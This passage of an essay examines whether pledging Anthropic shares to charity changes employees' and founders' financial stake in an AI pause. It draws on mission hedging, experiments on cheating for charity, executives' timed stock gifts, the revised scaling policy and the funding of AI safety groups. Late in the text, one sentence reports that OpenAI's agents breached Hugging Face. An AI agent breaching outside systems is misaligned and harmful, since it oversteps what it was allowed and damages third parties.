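That could greatly change how a pledge affects an employee's stake. The early employee with a 3-to-1 match has a stronger stake after pledging if her charity weight *w* is above 0.25. Suppose she now values a dollar for these causes as much as a dollar of her own, so *w* is 1. Once the new money arrives, *w* falls to about 0.26.

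If the share price fell 40%, the causes would also lose some better grants, so the average lost dollar would be worth about 0.3. With half her shares pledged, her stake would then be about 11% larger than without a pledge, compared with 150% larger if *w* were fixed at 1. The later employee, who pledges a quarter at 1-to-1, would have a stake about 10% smaller than without a pledge. The many new donors who make a price fall so damaging for a cause therefore also make each lost dollar less valuable.

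### Giving early, or waiting

Some people without Anthropic shares expected this in late 2025 and considered giving more before the money arrived. Suppose a charity expects $1.1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 raises its budget by 9% this year but by only 1% next year. The charity may also need a year to hire people before it can use a large gift well.

A pause would weaken the case for giving early, though not enough to reverse it. If the pause cut next year's money to $5 million, the extra $100,000 would add 2%. But donors who gave the year before would have lost nothing, and their grants might have kept the charity running. Anthropic's staff mostly can't give early because of the lock-up.

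Donors who are willing to wait have less to lose from a short pause. Suppose the shares fall from $100 to $70 during a six-month pause and then recover fully. A fund that has to sell at $70 loses 30%, while one that planned to hold the shares for ten years loses nothing.

Donors have long argued about whether it makes sense to wait before giving. One participant in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* compared spending $1 million now with investing it for a century at 7% a year. The money would grow to $868 million, but if poor countries had become rich by then, saving a life might cost $9 million instead of $3,500. In that case, the money would save 96 lives in 2126, compared with 285 if spent now.

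Another participant replied with the example of a country that would stagnate for two centuries without help. Giving $1 million now has a 1% chance of starting the country's growth, while giving the larger sum in a century has a 4% chance. Waiting then does twice as much good, because the chance of success is four times as high, though the benefits last half as long. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that waiting can do more good, and it doesn't help much with a decision about 2027. Donors who think the next few years of AI development matter most can't wait, so even a brief fall in the share price could do lasting damage to their plans, unless the pause also postponed the danger.

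### Holding the industry you worry about

A climate charity might deliberately own oil shares. If oil companies do unexpectedly well, emissions are probably higher and the charity needs more money, but its shares are also worth more. If the industry shrinks, the charity loses money but also needs it less. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran analyzed the case for this strategy, called mission hedging, in foundation endowments.

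The same reasoning could apply to a donor who worries about AI. Suppose she has $1 million of shares and thinks continued scaling and a general pause are equally likely. The shares will be worth $1.5 million if scaling continues and $500,000 after a pause, so their expected value is still $1 million. Suppose also that a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if scaling continues as it does after a pause.

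If one unit of good is what $1 million does when spent after a pause, her shares would do 4.5 units in the first case (1.5 × 3) and 0.5 in the second, an average of 2.5. Government bonds would leave her with $1 million either way, which would do 3 units or 1, an average of 2. The shares do 25% more good on average, even though they are worth the same as the bonds on average.

A pause would reduce what this donor's giving achieves from 4.5 to 0.5, but that drop overstates her stake against a pause. Most of it comes from there being less danger left to reduce, which is what she wanted. The fall in share price takes away money she would have spent after the pause, so that loss should be valued by what money can do then. For her, that is only a third of what it can do while scaling continues. A malaria donor's loss should not be discounted this way, because bed nets are just as useful with or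 without a pause.

Safety money could also become more useful in a pause. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when nobody could learn much about dangerous behavior from models too weak to show it. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. If so, researchers might do their most valuable work during the pause and need money to do it. If we reverse the example, so that a dollar does three times as much good after a pause, the shares do 1.5 units of good on average and the bonds do 2. The donor's stake would then be strong, and she ought to sell the shares.

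It's hard to know which version is closer to the truth. Once everyone had stopped, a campaigner for a pause might have little left to spend money on, while an independent laboratory with a five-year research plan might have time to finish it. AI companies could pay for much of the research, but not for researchers whose job is to check the companies' work.

Anthropic stock may be a poor hedge even for donors who want one. If Anthropic paused alone, its shares could fall steeply while its rivals carried on, so safety donors would lose money while the danger stayed about the same. The same could happen if Anthropic fell behind or an accident frightened its customers. Chipmakers' shares depend more on how much the whole industry builds, and they fell in September when the industry's leaders talked about slowing. A donor-advised fund could in principle sell its Anthropic shares and buy Nvidia,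 though an Anthropic employee may feel she knows her own company better.

### The advice to diversify

Advisers usually tell donors to sell, as they would anyone with a fortune in one stock. The finance scholar Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 US stocks going back to 1926 and found that most earned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills. About 4% of companies accounted for all the market's net gain. Anthropic may well turn out to be one of the 4%, and its staff have done very well so far by keeping their shares.

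The argument for selling is stronger when many donors hold the same stock. Under the logarithmic model, if a fall in the stock's price halves a cause's budget, each remaining dollar does twice as much good. A donor whose fund sold earlier still has her full budget then. Something similar happened in effective altruism in 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost one of its largest funders.

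Suppose a malaria donor's cause depends entirely on shares that are equally likely to rise or fall by half. Under the logarithmic model, she should be willing to give up about 13% of the money to swap them for bonds. That is an upper limit, since malaria charities have many other sources of funding. It would be a mistake for her to wait for certainty about Anthropic's future before selling any shares, though she might reasonably keep some if she expects them to grow strongly.

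Mission hedging doesn't require every safety donor to keep shares either. A few large donors could hold enough to provide extra money if scaling sped up, while the rest sold theirs and kept charities running if share prices fell. Each donor would probably prefer to keep their shares, especially after a year like this one.

### Who still has a lot to lose

The table combines the assumptions about share price with those about need. It is based on a $100 giving budget and a one-year pause, with the share price assumed to fall 36% if Anthropic pauses alone and 9% if everyone pauses. Losses are in dollars that each do as much good as a dollar does now.

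| Donor | Anthropic stops alone | Everyone stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malaria, fund still holds the shares | $36 | $9 |
| AI safety, where a general pause halves the value of money | $36 | $4.50 |
| AI safety, where a general pause doubles the value of money | $36 | $18 |
| Any cause, fund has sold for bonds | $0 | $0 |

Each donor who still holds the shares loses more if Anthropic stops alone than in a general pause, even the donor whose research would be most valuable in a general pause. The malaria donor would lose about as much from a five-year general pause as from Anthropic stopping alone for a year, so Anthropic's staff would also have to care how long a coordinated slowdown was likely to last.

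An employee probably has the strongest charitable stake if she funds a small, neglected cause, can't yet sell her shares, and has colleagues who hold the same shares and fund the same cause. If she is the main donor to a laboratory with a dozen researchers, a 36% fall could close it, and no other funder may be ready to take over.

The founders have far more money at risk, an average of $23 billion each in pledged shares at the 3 December price. That is too much to spend on the best grants alone, so each dollar of a founder's last billion probably matters much less to them than each dollar of her last $100,000 does to her. A founder who wants to end extreme poverty could still use all of it. But on these assumptions, such a founder would lose four times as much from Anthropic stopping alone for a year as from a law that stopped everyone.

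## Whether money meant for charity sways judgement

A founder could judge the case for a pause in scaling fairly even if it would cut their planned gifts by billions. Losing money meant for charity may sway people less than losing money meant for their family, or sway them differently. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied this by letting people cheat for small sums and varying who gets the money.

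### Cheating when somebody else benefits

Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, asked 262 people to unscramble nine words online and report which ones they had solved. They had to solve the words in order, and the third set of letters spelled only "taguan", an obscure flying squirrel. None of the 30 people in a trial run had found it, so almost anyone who claimed to have solved it was lying. Participants had a reason to lie, because those who admitted they were stuck earned nothing for the easier words that followed.

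Among people who earned $2 a word for themselves, 22% claimed the third word. The share was 37% when the $2 was split evenly with a stranger and 43% when it was split evenly with a friend. When a stranger got the full $2, 16% claimed the word.

Under the stake formula, each extra word was worth $2 to someone who kept everything and 1 + *w* dollars to someone who shared, where *w* is now the value they put on the other person's dollar. Sharing should therefore increase cheating only if *w* is above 1. Participants said they would rather have an extra dollar themselves than see a friend get it, which implies a *w* below 1, yet they cheated more when they shared. Wiltermuth argues that helping someone else gives people an excuse to cheat. Participants did rate cheating as slightly less unethical when another person also gained (5.84 on a seven-point scale, against 6.10).

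If the same thing happens with shares, a pledge could reduce what a donor would lose from a pause and still make the donor more willing to act on that loss.

The result for strangers is fragile, though. The rate for people who kept $2 a word is 21% in Wiltermuth's text but 22% in the table, a difference of one person out of 67. Chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time with the lower figure and about 8% with the higher one. When the groups are pooled, the rate is 40% for those that shared the money and 24% for those that kept it, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. In a further experiment, 112 people looked for pairs of numbers in grids, five of which contained no pair. On average, they claimed to have solved 1.14 of those five when a stranger shared the money and 0.68 when they kept it all.

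Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2013), in *Self-serving altruism*, reported a larger effect. In one of their three experiments, with 107 students, 56% cheated when a stranger shared the money, compared with 28% when they kept the same total for themselves. These figures deserve very little weight, because nobody can check them. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #90* (2023), a page recording where the paper's data came from, both of Gino's co-authors say they never had the raw data and none are available to reproduce the results. Ayal adds that he keeps finding the effect in his own later projects, which were unpublished at the time.

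### When the other party is a charity

Experiments in which a stranger benefits are a poor guide to how people act for a cause they chose. In *Drawing the line somewhere*, Lewis, Bardis and colleagues (2012) had 94 students at the University of Bath roll a die under a cup and report the number. Cancer Research UK got 10p for each point. About a quarter reported a six, whereas a fair die would give a sixth, and from this Lewis and colleagues estimated that 9% had lied. An earlier study in which people kept the money had found 2.5%, so Lewis and colleagues suggested that charity encourages more lying than personal gain.

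But nobody in their own experiment kept the money, and the earlier study offered up to $6 rather than 60p. *Lying behavior when payoffs are shared with charity* (Chua, Chang and Riambau, 2022) tested both situations in one experiment. In it, 524 people in Singapore rolled a die alone in a room and were randomly assigned to keep all, some or none of what they earned. The rest went to a charity that each participant picked from a list of five. When charity got everything, 24.5% reported a six, the same as in the Bath experiment. When participants kept everything, 32% did, so the conclusion drawn from the Bath result didn't hold up.

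No one can tell which individuals lied, but the shortage of low numbers gives an estimate for each group:

| Share of the money participants kept | Participants | Estimated liars, among those who rolled 1 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 108 | 25% |
| 90% | 101 | 21% |
| 50% | 110 | 25% |
| 10% | 103 | 29% |
| None | 102 | 10% |

People seemed to lie only when they gained something themselves, but the size of the gain hardly mattered. If the same were true of shares, a founder who gave away 80% would be as biased as before, and giving away the last 20% would remove much of the bias. A founder who stopped at 98% to keep a vote would still have a personal stake. However, each group had only about 100 people, so each estimate could easily be off by 14 percentage points, and lying may decline somewhat as people keep less.

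Chua and colleagues also asked participants afterwards whether they had been honest. Of an estimated 18 liars who had kept all the money, one admitted lying, compared with 22 of an estimated 59 in the groups where charity got a share. Lying seems to be easier to admit when it is partly for charity, just as a loss to charity may be easier to defend in public than a personal loss.

Anthropic's match differs from these splits because it adds charitable money on top. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to the match. Its 144 participants, mostly Hungarian students, rolled a die 20 times and could win money only by reporting the same number as a partner who had gone first. The partner was really a computer. For half of the participants, a win also sent 300 forints, less than a euro, to a charity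 they had chosen, at no cost to themselves.

An honest player would match 3⅓ times on average. The typical player matched three times without a charity and four or five times with one, depending on whether the partner appeared honest. The difference was statistically clear only when the partner appeared dishonest.

It's hard to say why the donation increased cheating, because it gave people both an excuse and more to win. Someone who cared about the charity would have had reason to cheat more even without an excuse. Both effects would push an employee whose donations are matched in the same direction.

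### Whether more money pulls harder

People may not respond to a giving budget in proportion to its size, although the stake formula counts a budget of four shares as four times as important as a budget of one. Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2014), in *Corporate Philanthropy and Productivity*, found that online workers became 13% more productive when their employer donated to a charity of their choice. The increase did not depend on the size of the donation or on whether it was tied to their output.

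Imas (2014) found in *Working for the “warm glow”* that people worked harder for charity than for themselves when the pay was low. Raising the pay made them work harder for themselves but not for charity, and the gap disappeared. The two motives may also interfere with each other. In *Incentives and Prosocial Discomfort*, Steward, Macis and colleagues asked people to endure physical discomfort to raise money for charity. More of them agreed when the donation was larger, but the size of the donation mattered less when they were also earning money for themselves.

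On this evidence, a 3-to-1 match might sway an employee little more than a 1-to-1 match, although it puts twice as many shares in her giving budget for each one she pledges. The earlier examples, in which the match accounted for most of the effect, would then exaggerate its influence on her judgement. But the workers in these experiments were responding to small donations, often for a few minutes' effort. An employee who has planned $20 million of grants and knows which ones she would have to cancel may pay much closer attention to the amount.

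### From a die to a decision about a pause

An engineer who underestimates the danger of a new model may sincerely believe her assessment, unlike someone who knowingly reports a six after rolling a two. Bargaining experiments are closer to her situation because they measure how people interpret evidence.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews studies in which people read the details of a legal dispute and then tried to settle it as plaintiff or defendant, with roles assigned at random. People tended to think that a fair outcome was one that favoured their own side, and this bias often kept them from settling. Because the roles were random, people's earlier opinions couldn't explain the difference between the two sides. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a repeat of one of these experiments, with largely similar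 results. It describes how knowing their role affects how people read the facts of the case, which makes agreement harder.

Studies don't always find self-serving beliefs. *Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2025) repeated a different well-known experiment with more people and found no such bias. If anything, participants' beliefs leaned the other way.

Staff at an AI company read most of the evidence about their models after they have acquired shares in the company, and often after they have pledged some to charity. They are like participants in the bargaining studies who knew which side they were on before they read the case file, which is a reason to expect some bias from shares they hold for their own benefit. Those participants were bargaining for their own money, so the studies offer less support for expecting the same bias from shares meant for charity.

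The strength of any bias is guesswork, because a laboratory differs so much from a decision about a pause. Wiltermuth's participants could gain at most $12 by lying about "taguan". People can also be more generous with small sums than with large ones. *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* compared gifts from sums of up to €1,000. People still shared about a fifth of €1,000, but the habit of giving everything away, which is common in small experiments on charity, disappeared.

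Ambiguity probably makes the problem worse at an AI company. Wiltermuth cites research in which negotiators misrepresented unfavourable information more often when it was vague. Nobody can directly observe how dangerous the next model is, so staff have plenty of room to choose a convenient estimate.

On the other hand, cheating in these experiments cost a researcher a few dollars, whereas a wrong decision about a pause could kill the donor and the people she hopes to help. She also has months to think and colleagues to argue with, though they may not correct her, since most of them own the same stock. And even when people would keep the money themselves, they often don't cheat for it. Across 90 experiments that Chua and colleagues cite, participants passed up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

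### Chief executives who gave away their own stock

David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, studied people with far more money at stake. His paper *Deductio ad absurdum* (2008) covers 150 gifts of at least $1 million in stock that 89 chairmen and chief executives of American companies made to their own family foundations between 2003 and 2005.

On average, the share price rose before the gift, peaked on its reported date, and fell by 2% to 3% relative to the market over the next four weeks. Giving at the peak brings the largest tax deduction. Some donors seem to have known in advance how the price would move. Executives made five gifts in the week before their companies announced quarterly results, and four of those announcements lowered the price. They made 18 gifts on the day of the announcement or just after it, and 15 of those announcements had raised the price.

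Other executives may have chosen the date of their gift afterwards. Outside December, gifts to family foundations tended to look better timed the longer the executive had waited to report them, as one would expect if some were backdating gifts to a day when the share price was high. Backdating is harder now because, since 2023, company insiders have had to report gifts of stock within two business days.

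Share prices fell relative to the market after about 60% of the gifts. Chance alone should produce about 50%, so Yermack inferred that roughly one gift in five was deliberately timed. With only 150 gifts, the true share could be from about one in 25 to slightly more than one in three. The share may also be lower than he estimated, because slightly more than half of all stocks trail the market average in an ordinary month. If his estimate is right, a well-timed gift of $3 million saved the donor about $150,000 in tax.

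These executives could never take the shares back, yet some apparently still timed their gifts to benefit themselves. So giving shares to charity doesn't necessarily remove private motives. A founder who expected a pause to lower the share price would have the same reason to donate beforehand, although limits on tax deductions would reduce the benefit.

The study can't show whether the executives ran their companies differently to protect their foundations' money. They had some reason to, since the typical foundation held 58% of its assets in the donor's own company. But the typical executive had placed only about 4% of his shares in his foundation, and any influence from that 4% would be very hard to detect alongside the influence of the 96% he still owned. For an Anthropic founder who had honoured the pledge, the charitable part would be four times the private part.

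Among executives' stock gifts of more than $1 million in Yermack's data, about 82% by value went to the executives' own families or to trusts and partnerships that they controlled. A future report that a founder has given away $1 billion of Anthropic stock therefore wouldn't by itself show that a charity received it.

### What people close to Anthropic have said

None of these studies compares AI company staff who pledged shares with colleagues who didn't. A simple comparison could also mislead, because people who care less about money may be more likely to pledge. The remaining evidence is the public record of what people with shares have said and done.

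Holden Karnofsky has been unusually open about the conflict. In 2024, as he was leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to work on AI policy, he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei. A reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money from a pause, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as selling shares.

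Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all her shares. He said it was her decision and that the shares carried important votes. He also doubted that getting rid of them would help much, because he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, "equity or no". He added that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He wrote that almost everything he argued for should lower the value of the shares if it affected them at all.

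A person who argues against their own financial interest deserves some credit, but it is easy to say you would pause AI development worldwide when you have no power to do so. It would be more telling if Karnofsky supported a specific pause that had a real chance of happening and would cost his family billions. His remark about marriage is probably more useful. The founders and many of their staff are tied to Anthropic by friendship, family and years of work, and pledging shares doesn't remove those ties.

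Dario Amodei came to support a slowdown in the same year that Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled, while his pledge stayed the same. If the growing sums had determined his opinion, he would probably have moved the other way. They could still have influenced which kind of slowdown he supports.

Public statements are also hard to rely on as evidence because they can move the share price. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A company about to sell shares has a reason to sound normal, whatever its founders believe or plan to do with their money.

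Decisions that cost money are better evidence. In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine ways Anthropic's conduct seemed to conflict with its mission, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei answered with things the company had done for safety at commercial cost, such as supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular and putting strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models.

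Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Amodei's reply and accepts that these choices had substantial costs, though he thinks other considerations compelled the company to make several of them. The choices would have reduced both giving budgets and private fortunes, so neither charitable nor personal stakes always determine what the company does. However, a long pause would cost far more, and people who accept a small financial loss may still refuse a large one.

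### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Calvin's list describes the new version as abandoning the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Karnofsky, who had said he would pause AI development worldwide, led the revision. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want everyone to stop and still think one company stopping alone would achieve little.

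It's easy to see how shares could have influenced the decision. An unplanned pause by Anthropic alone is the kind that would hurt shareholders most, and the new policy made one less likely. Anthropic also finished a funding round and opened its staff tender offer that month. (A fast-growing private company is often raising money, though, so the timing means little.)

However, people without any shares could have made the same choice, because a company that fears its rivals will pull ahead has a reason not to promise to stop alone. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also described a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and said this works much better if the company is at the frontier. Anyone who believes that would be reluctant to stop alone, whether they planned to donate their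 money or spend it on themselves.

Amodei says Anthropic has held this view for many years. If so, the view came before the founders' shares gained most of their value. But the founders have owned shares for as long as they have run the company, so nobody can compare their decisions with and without that stake.

Suppose there is an even chance that shares sway Anthropic's decisions about safety, and that the company had a 90% chance of dropping the commitment if they do and an 80% chance if they don't, because of competition and belief. Learning that Anthropic dropped it should then raise the estimated probability that shares sway its decisions from 50% to only about 53%. The percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the other explanations predict the decision nearly as well. Separating the influence of private money from that of charitable money is even harder, because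 a pause would reduce the value of both.

Whatever the motive, the change removed some protection against bias. Anthropic first published the policy in 2023, when its shares were worth a small fraction of what they are now, so the people who made a rule then about when to stop had much less to lose by following it. Under the new policy, the company would have to judge whether to stop unilaterally when the danger appears, and the people judging would know what their shares were worth by then.

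The trustees own no shares, so it would help to know what they thought of the change. The founders' shares would be a less likely explanation if the trustees independently favoured it on the same evidence, and a more likely one if they opposed it, although the trustees might also differ from the founders in how much they know about AI or how much they like running a company at the frontier.

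## Whether charities funded by the shares gain a stake of their own

People who own no Anthropic shares can still lose out if the share price falls, because their charity may depend on donations funded by those shares. Buddy Shah, one of Anthropic's trustees, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the kind of global health charity that the company's donors may well support. Nothing public suggests that this affects his judgement. But if donors' money reaches charities like his, a pledge could weaken the donor's own financial interest in scaling while giving one to people who never held shares. This would matter most for groups that assess AI companies or campaign for a pause.

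### Losing value and losing donors

Suppose an AI safety charity spends $10 million a year and gets $6 million of it from Anthropic staff. If Anthropic paused alone for a year and the share price fell 36%, the charity could lose about $2.2 million a year. Selling donated shares on the day they arrive would protect the money it already has, but not next year's gifts.

Even so, the share price gives this charity little reason to keep quiet. One report calling for a pause would hardly change the chance of a pause. If it raised the chance by 0.1 percentage points, the charity's expected loss from the lower price would be about $2,200. If the report also had a 5% chance of driving away all the Anthropic donors, that would add an expected loss of $300,000. These numbers are invented, but the second loss is likely to be much larger under most reasonable assumptions. A charity that depends on Anthropic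 donors therefore has much more reason to worry about offending them than about lowering the share price.

This can matter even if donors never threaten anyone. Some critics within effective altruism argue that the movement sent many of its members into AI companies by ranking AI safety among its top causes. Some of those members became rich and now plan to give to groups that share their outlook, including some that evaluate their employer. They read the same research, share many friends and often use the same advisers. If each of them prefers practical work with AI companies to campaigning against the companies, pause groups will get very little, even though nobody planned it. The charities that do get money won't need to change their views, because donors will have picked ones they already agree with.

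The fullest version of this argument includes several objections to it. Anthropic's staff hold varied views, and some dislike the company's decision to drop its commitment to pause. Employees of drug companies often give to groups that criticize the industry. Governments and older foundations are also paying for more AI safety work. The argument still holds if a few donors dissent, but only if most of the money comes from funders who lean the same way.

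It also predicts that, over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares will come to supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety charities, and that groups recommending binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest. The second prediction is a weak test, because such groups would also grow slowly if donors thought their campaigns didn't work.

### Where the money has gone so far

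Most Anthropic staff can't yet give away their shares, so the known gifts are small. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reported that donors connected with the AI industry had given about that much to farm animal welfare by late July. The estimate, which isn't limited to Anthropic, comes from Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare work. Much of the interest followed his August 2025 appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's technology podcast. A charity that campaigns for better conditions for chickens rarely has to take a position on pausing AI development.

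Political gifts bear more directly on the question. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The average of just over $12,500 per donor implies about 70 donors, a little over 1% of staff. These donors appear to favour candidates who want stricter rules for AI developers. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money in May to Public First, a political group that supports AI regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Canelakes reported that Anthropic itself had given $40 million during the year to Public First Action, its parent organisation.

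So people with Anthropic shares are willing to fund some limits on their own industry. But the company openly supports regulation, and rules that bind every developer may cost its shareholders little. None of these gifts went to a group that campaigns for a pause. The gifts are weak evidence about what staff will do, since most of their money is still locked up and gifts through donor-advised funds can be anonymous.

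PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn has therefore helped to pay for a campaign that would probably lower Anthropic's share price if it succeeded. In late 2024, however, the fund gave PauseAI US nothing in its main grant round, and the group had only enough money to last until the end of the year.

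Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused a different funder, Coefficient Giving, of not funding her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A grantmaker that thought the campaign was ineffective would have made the same decision, so the lack of a grant doesn't show which explanation is right.

Coefficient could greatly affect where Anthropic donors' money goes, because it now advises outside donors too. It invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. Its own money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Good Ventures, the foundation he started with Cari Tuna, had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. That is about a tenth of the giving budgets of Anthropic's staff. The Associated Press reported that the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit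 in 2025. They haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell which charities might depend on those shares.

Coefficient has acknowledged that it supplies a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and it has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. A charity that Coefficient rejects will have many more people to ask if about 2,650 staff donors choose their own grants, but if they leave the choice to Coefficient, the same few grantmakers will control much more money. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said he doesn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

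### Planning for money that hasn't arrived

The forecasts are far larger than the known gifts. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated at least $37 billion a year. Both figures depend on what AI companies are worth, and neither shows who will receive the money. Transformer expects groups that evaluate models or do technical safety research to benefit, but thinks PauseAI is unlikely to get much.

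Stan warned that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example was Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's money comes mostly from Facebook, so the grant is stronger evidence of dependence on a few donors than of dependence on AI share prices. Scrutiny could come to depend more on those prices if Anthropic's donors become the main funders.

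Some organisations are already preparing for the money. EA Funds, a grantmaker within effective altruism, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff, because it expects a lot of philanthropic money soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment to supply many more recipients with mobile phones. Its chief executive calls himself cautiously optimistic. A charity that hires this winter for gifts due next summer could be in trouble if the share price falls before they arrive.

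### A fund that gets more shares as the price rises

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund depends on growth more than an ordinary shareholding does. It holds 846.8 million shares, and the board may add up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone. The first increase could come at $124.50 a share, and the next two at about $187 and $280.

According to the S-1 rule that Token Runner quotes, the board can issue the shares only if the stock has closed above the $124.50 milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. Its average price over the ten days before the shares are issued must also be above the milestone. The stock nearly reached $124.50 in early December, but even if it closed above that price every day from 7 December, the board couldn't add shares until about mid-April 2027.

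The table compares the fund with a fixed holding of 846.8 million shares. It starts from the June share count and assumes that the board adds the full 2% each time and that the fund gives nothing away.

| Share price | Fixed holding | Fund with added shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $83.00 | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | $105 billion | $148 billion |
| $186.75 | $158 billion | $286 billion |
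| $280.13 | $237 billion | $528 billion |

When the share price rises by half, so does the value of the fixed holding, but the fund's value more than doubles. If a pause kept the stock at $83 when it would otherwise have reached $124.50 and stayed there, the fixed holding would be worth $35 billion less than without the pause, and the fund $77 billion less.

A short pause might only delay the extra shares. The rule allows no more than 30 closes below the milestone in the 120 days, so a badly timed dip of just over six weeks could delay the shares by several months. The rule increases what the fund gains from growth, but the fund keeps any shares it has already received if the price later falls.

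Anthropic presents the fund as an alternative to the escalating share awards that technology companies often give executives. Companies offer those awards partly to make executives care about the share price. Anthropic kept the escalating schedule but changed who gets the money, so a director who cares about the fund's causes has a similar reason to want growth.

It's less clear that charities will have this stake, because none has a right to the money. Anthropic's board will decide who gets it until the board approves another arrangement. The company has suggested helping workers harmed by AI, possibly through direct payments. It has also said that the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving, which would rule out much of what a pause campaign does. Token Runner notes that the S-1 doesn't repeat this promise. A charity that wanted a grant would have to ask the directors who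 oversee any decision to pause, and might be reluctant to criticize them beforehand.

### A charity that controls the company

Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. The Foundation is OpenAI's largest charitable shareholder. Anthropic's fund has no right to appoint Anthropic's board. Olson put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. That figure is probably out of date, because it implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the valuation at which investors bought shares in October 2025.

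If the foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth $130 billion, a 40% fall in the company's value would cost the foundation $52 billion. It would therefore lose a great deal from a pause that it can bring about through the board. Anthropic's trustees can also choose most of their company's directors, but their trust has no financial interest in the company and makes no grants. The OpenAI foundation's holding is mostly fixed, although it can receive more shares if OpenAI's price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That target is much more distant than Anthropic's next milestone.

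The terms that Delaware's attorney general obtained in 2025 offer some protection. When OpenAI's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. But a director could sincerely believe that the foundation's medical grants serve that mission, so the rule excludes private profit more clearly than it excludes money for charity.

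### Chocolate and medicine

Older foundations have relied on one company's stock for decades. In July 2002, the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School, a free boarding school for poor children in Pennsylvania, said it might sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. More than half of its money was in the stock, and a state official had encouraged it to diversify. Residents, workers and former pupils campaigned against a sale, partly because they feared for the town's jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block a sale temporarily. In September, the trustees rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the sale. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that the failure to sell cost the trust about $850 million.

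The trust's dependence on Hershey did influence its decision, but the share price can't explain why it kept its shares, because selling would have made it richer and safer. The pressure came from people whose town and jobs depended on the company. An AI safety charity could face similar pressure if its staff had friends and former colleagues at Anthropic, even if it took no money from them.

The Lilly Endowment in Indianapolis has depended on stock in the drug company Eli Lilly since the Lilly family founded it in 1937. The endowment's assets fell by more than half between 2000 and 2008, and its grants shrank. Demand for Eli Lilly's weight-loss drugs has since lifted the endowment's assets above $60 billion. There is little sign that these swings have made the endowment defend the drug industry. It gives mostly to religion, education and communities in Indiana, so its grants rarely conflict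 with the company's interests. A malaria charity that takes Anthropic money is in a similar position. A group that used the endowment's money to campaign for lower drug prices would be a better comparison for a group with Anthropic donors that campaigns to pause AI development.

### Rules about whose money to take

Some AI groups already limit whose money they accept. Transformer reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses personal gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. But Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, takes money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

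Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's staff could become a major source of donations for the groups that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could still depend on gifts of shares to pay its employees, so the rule may need to cover donations too.

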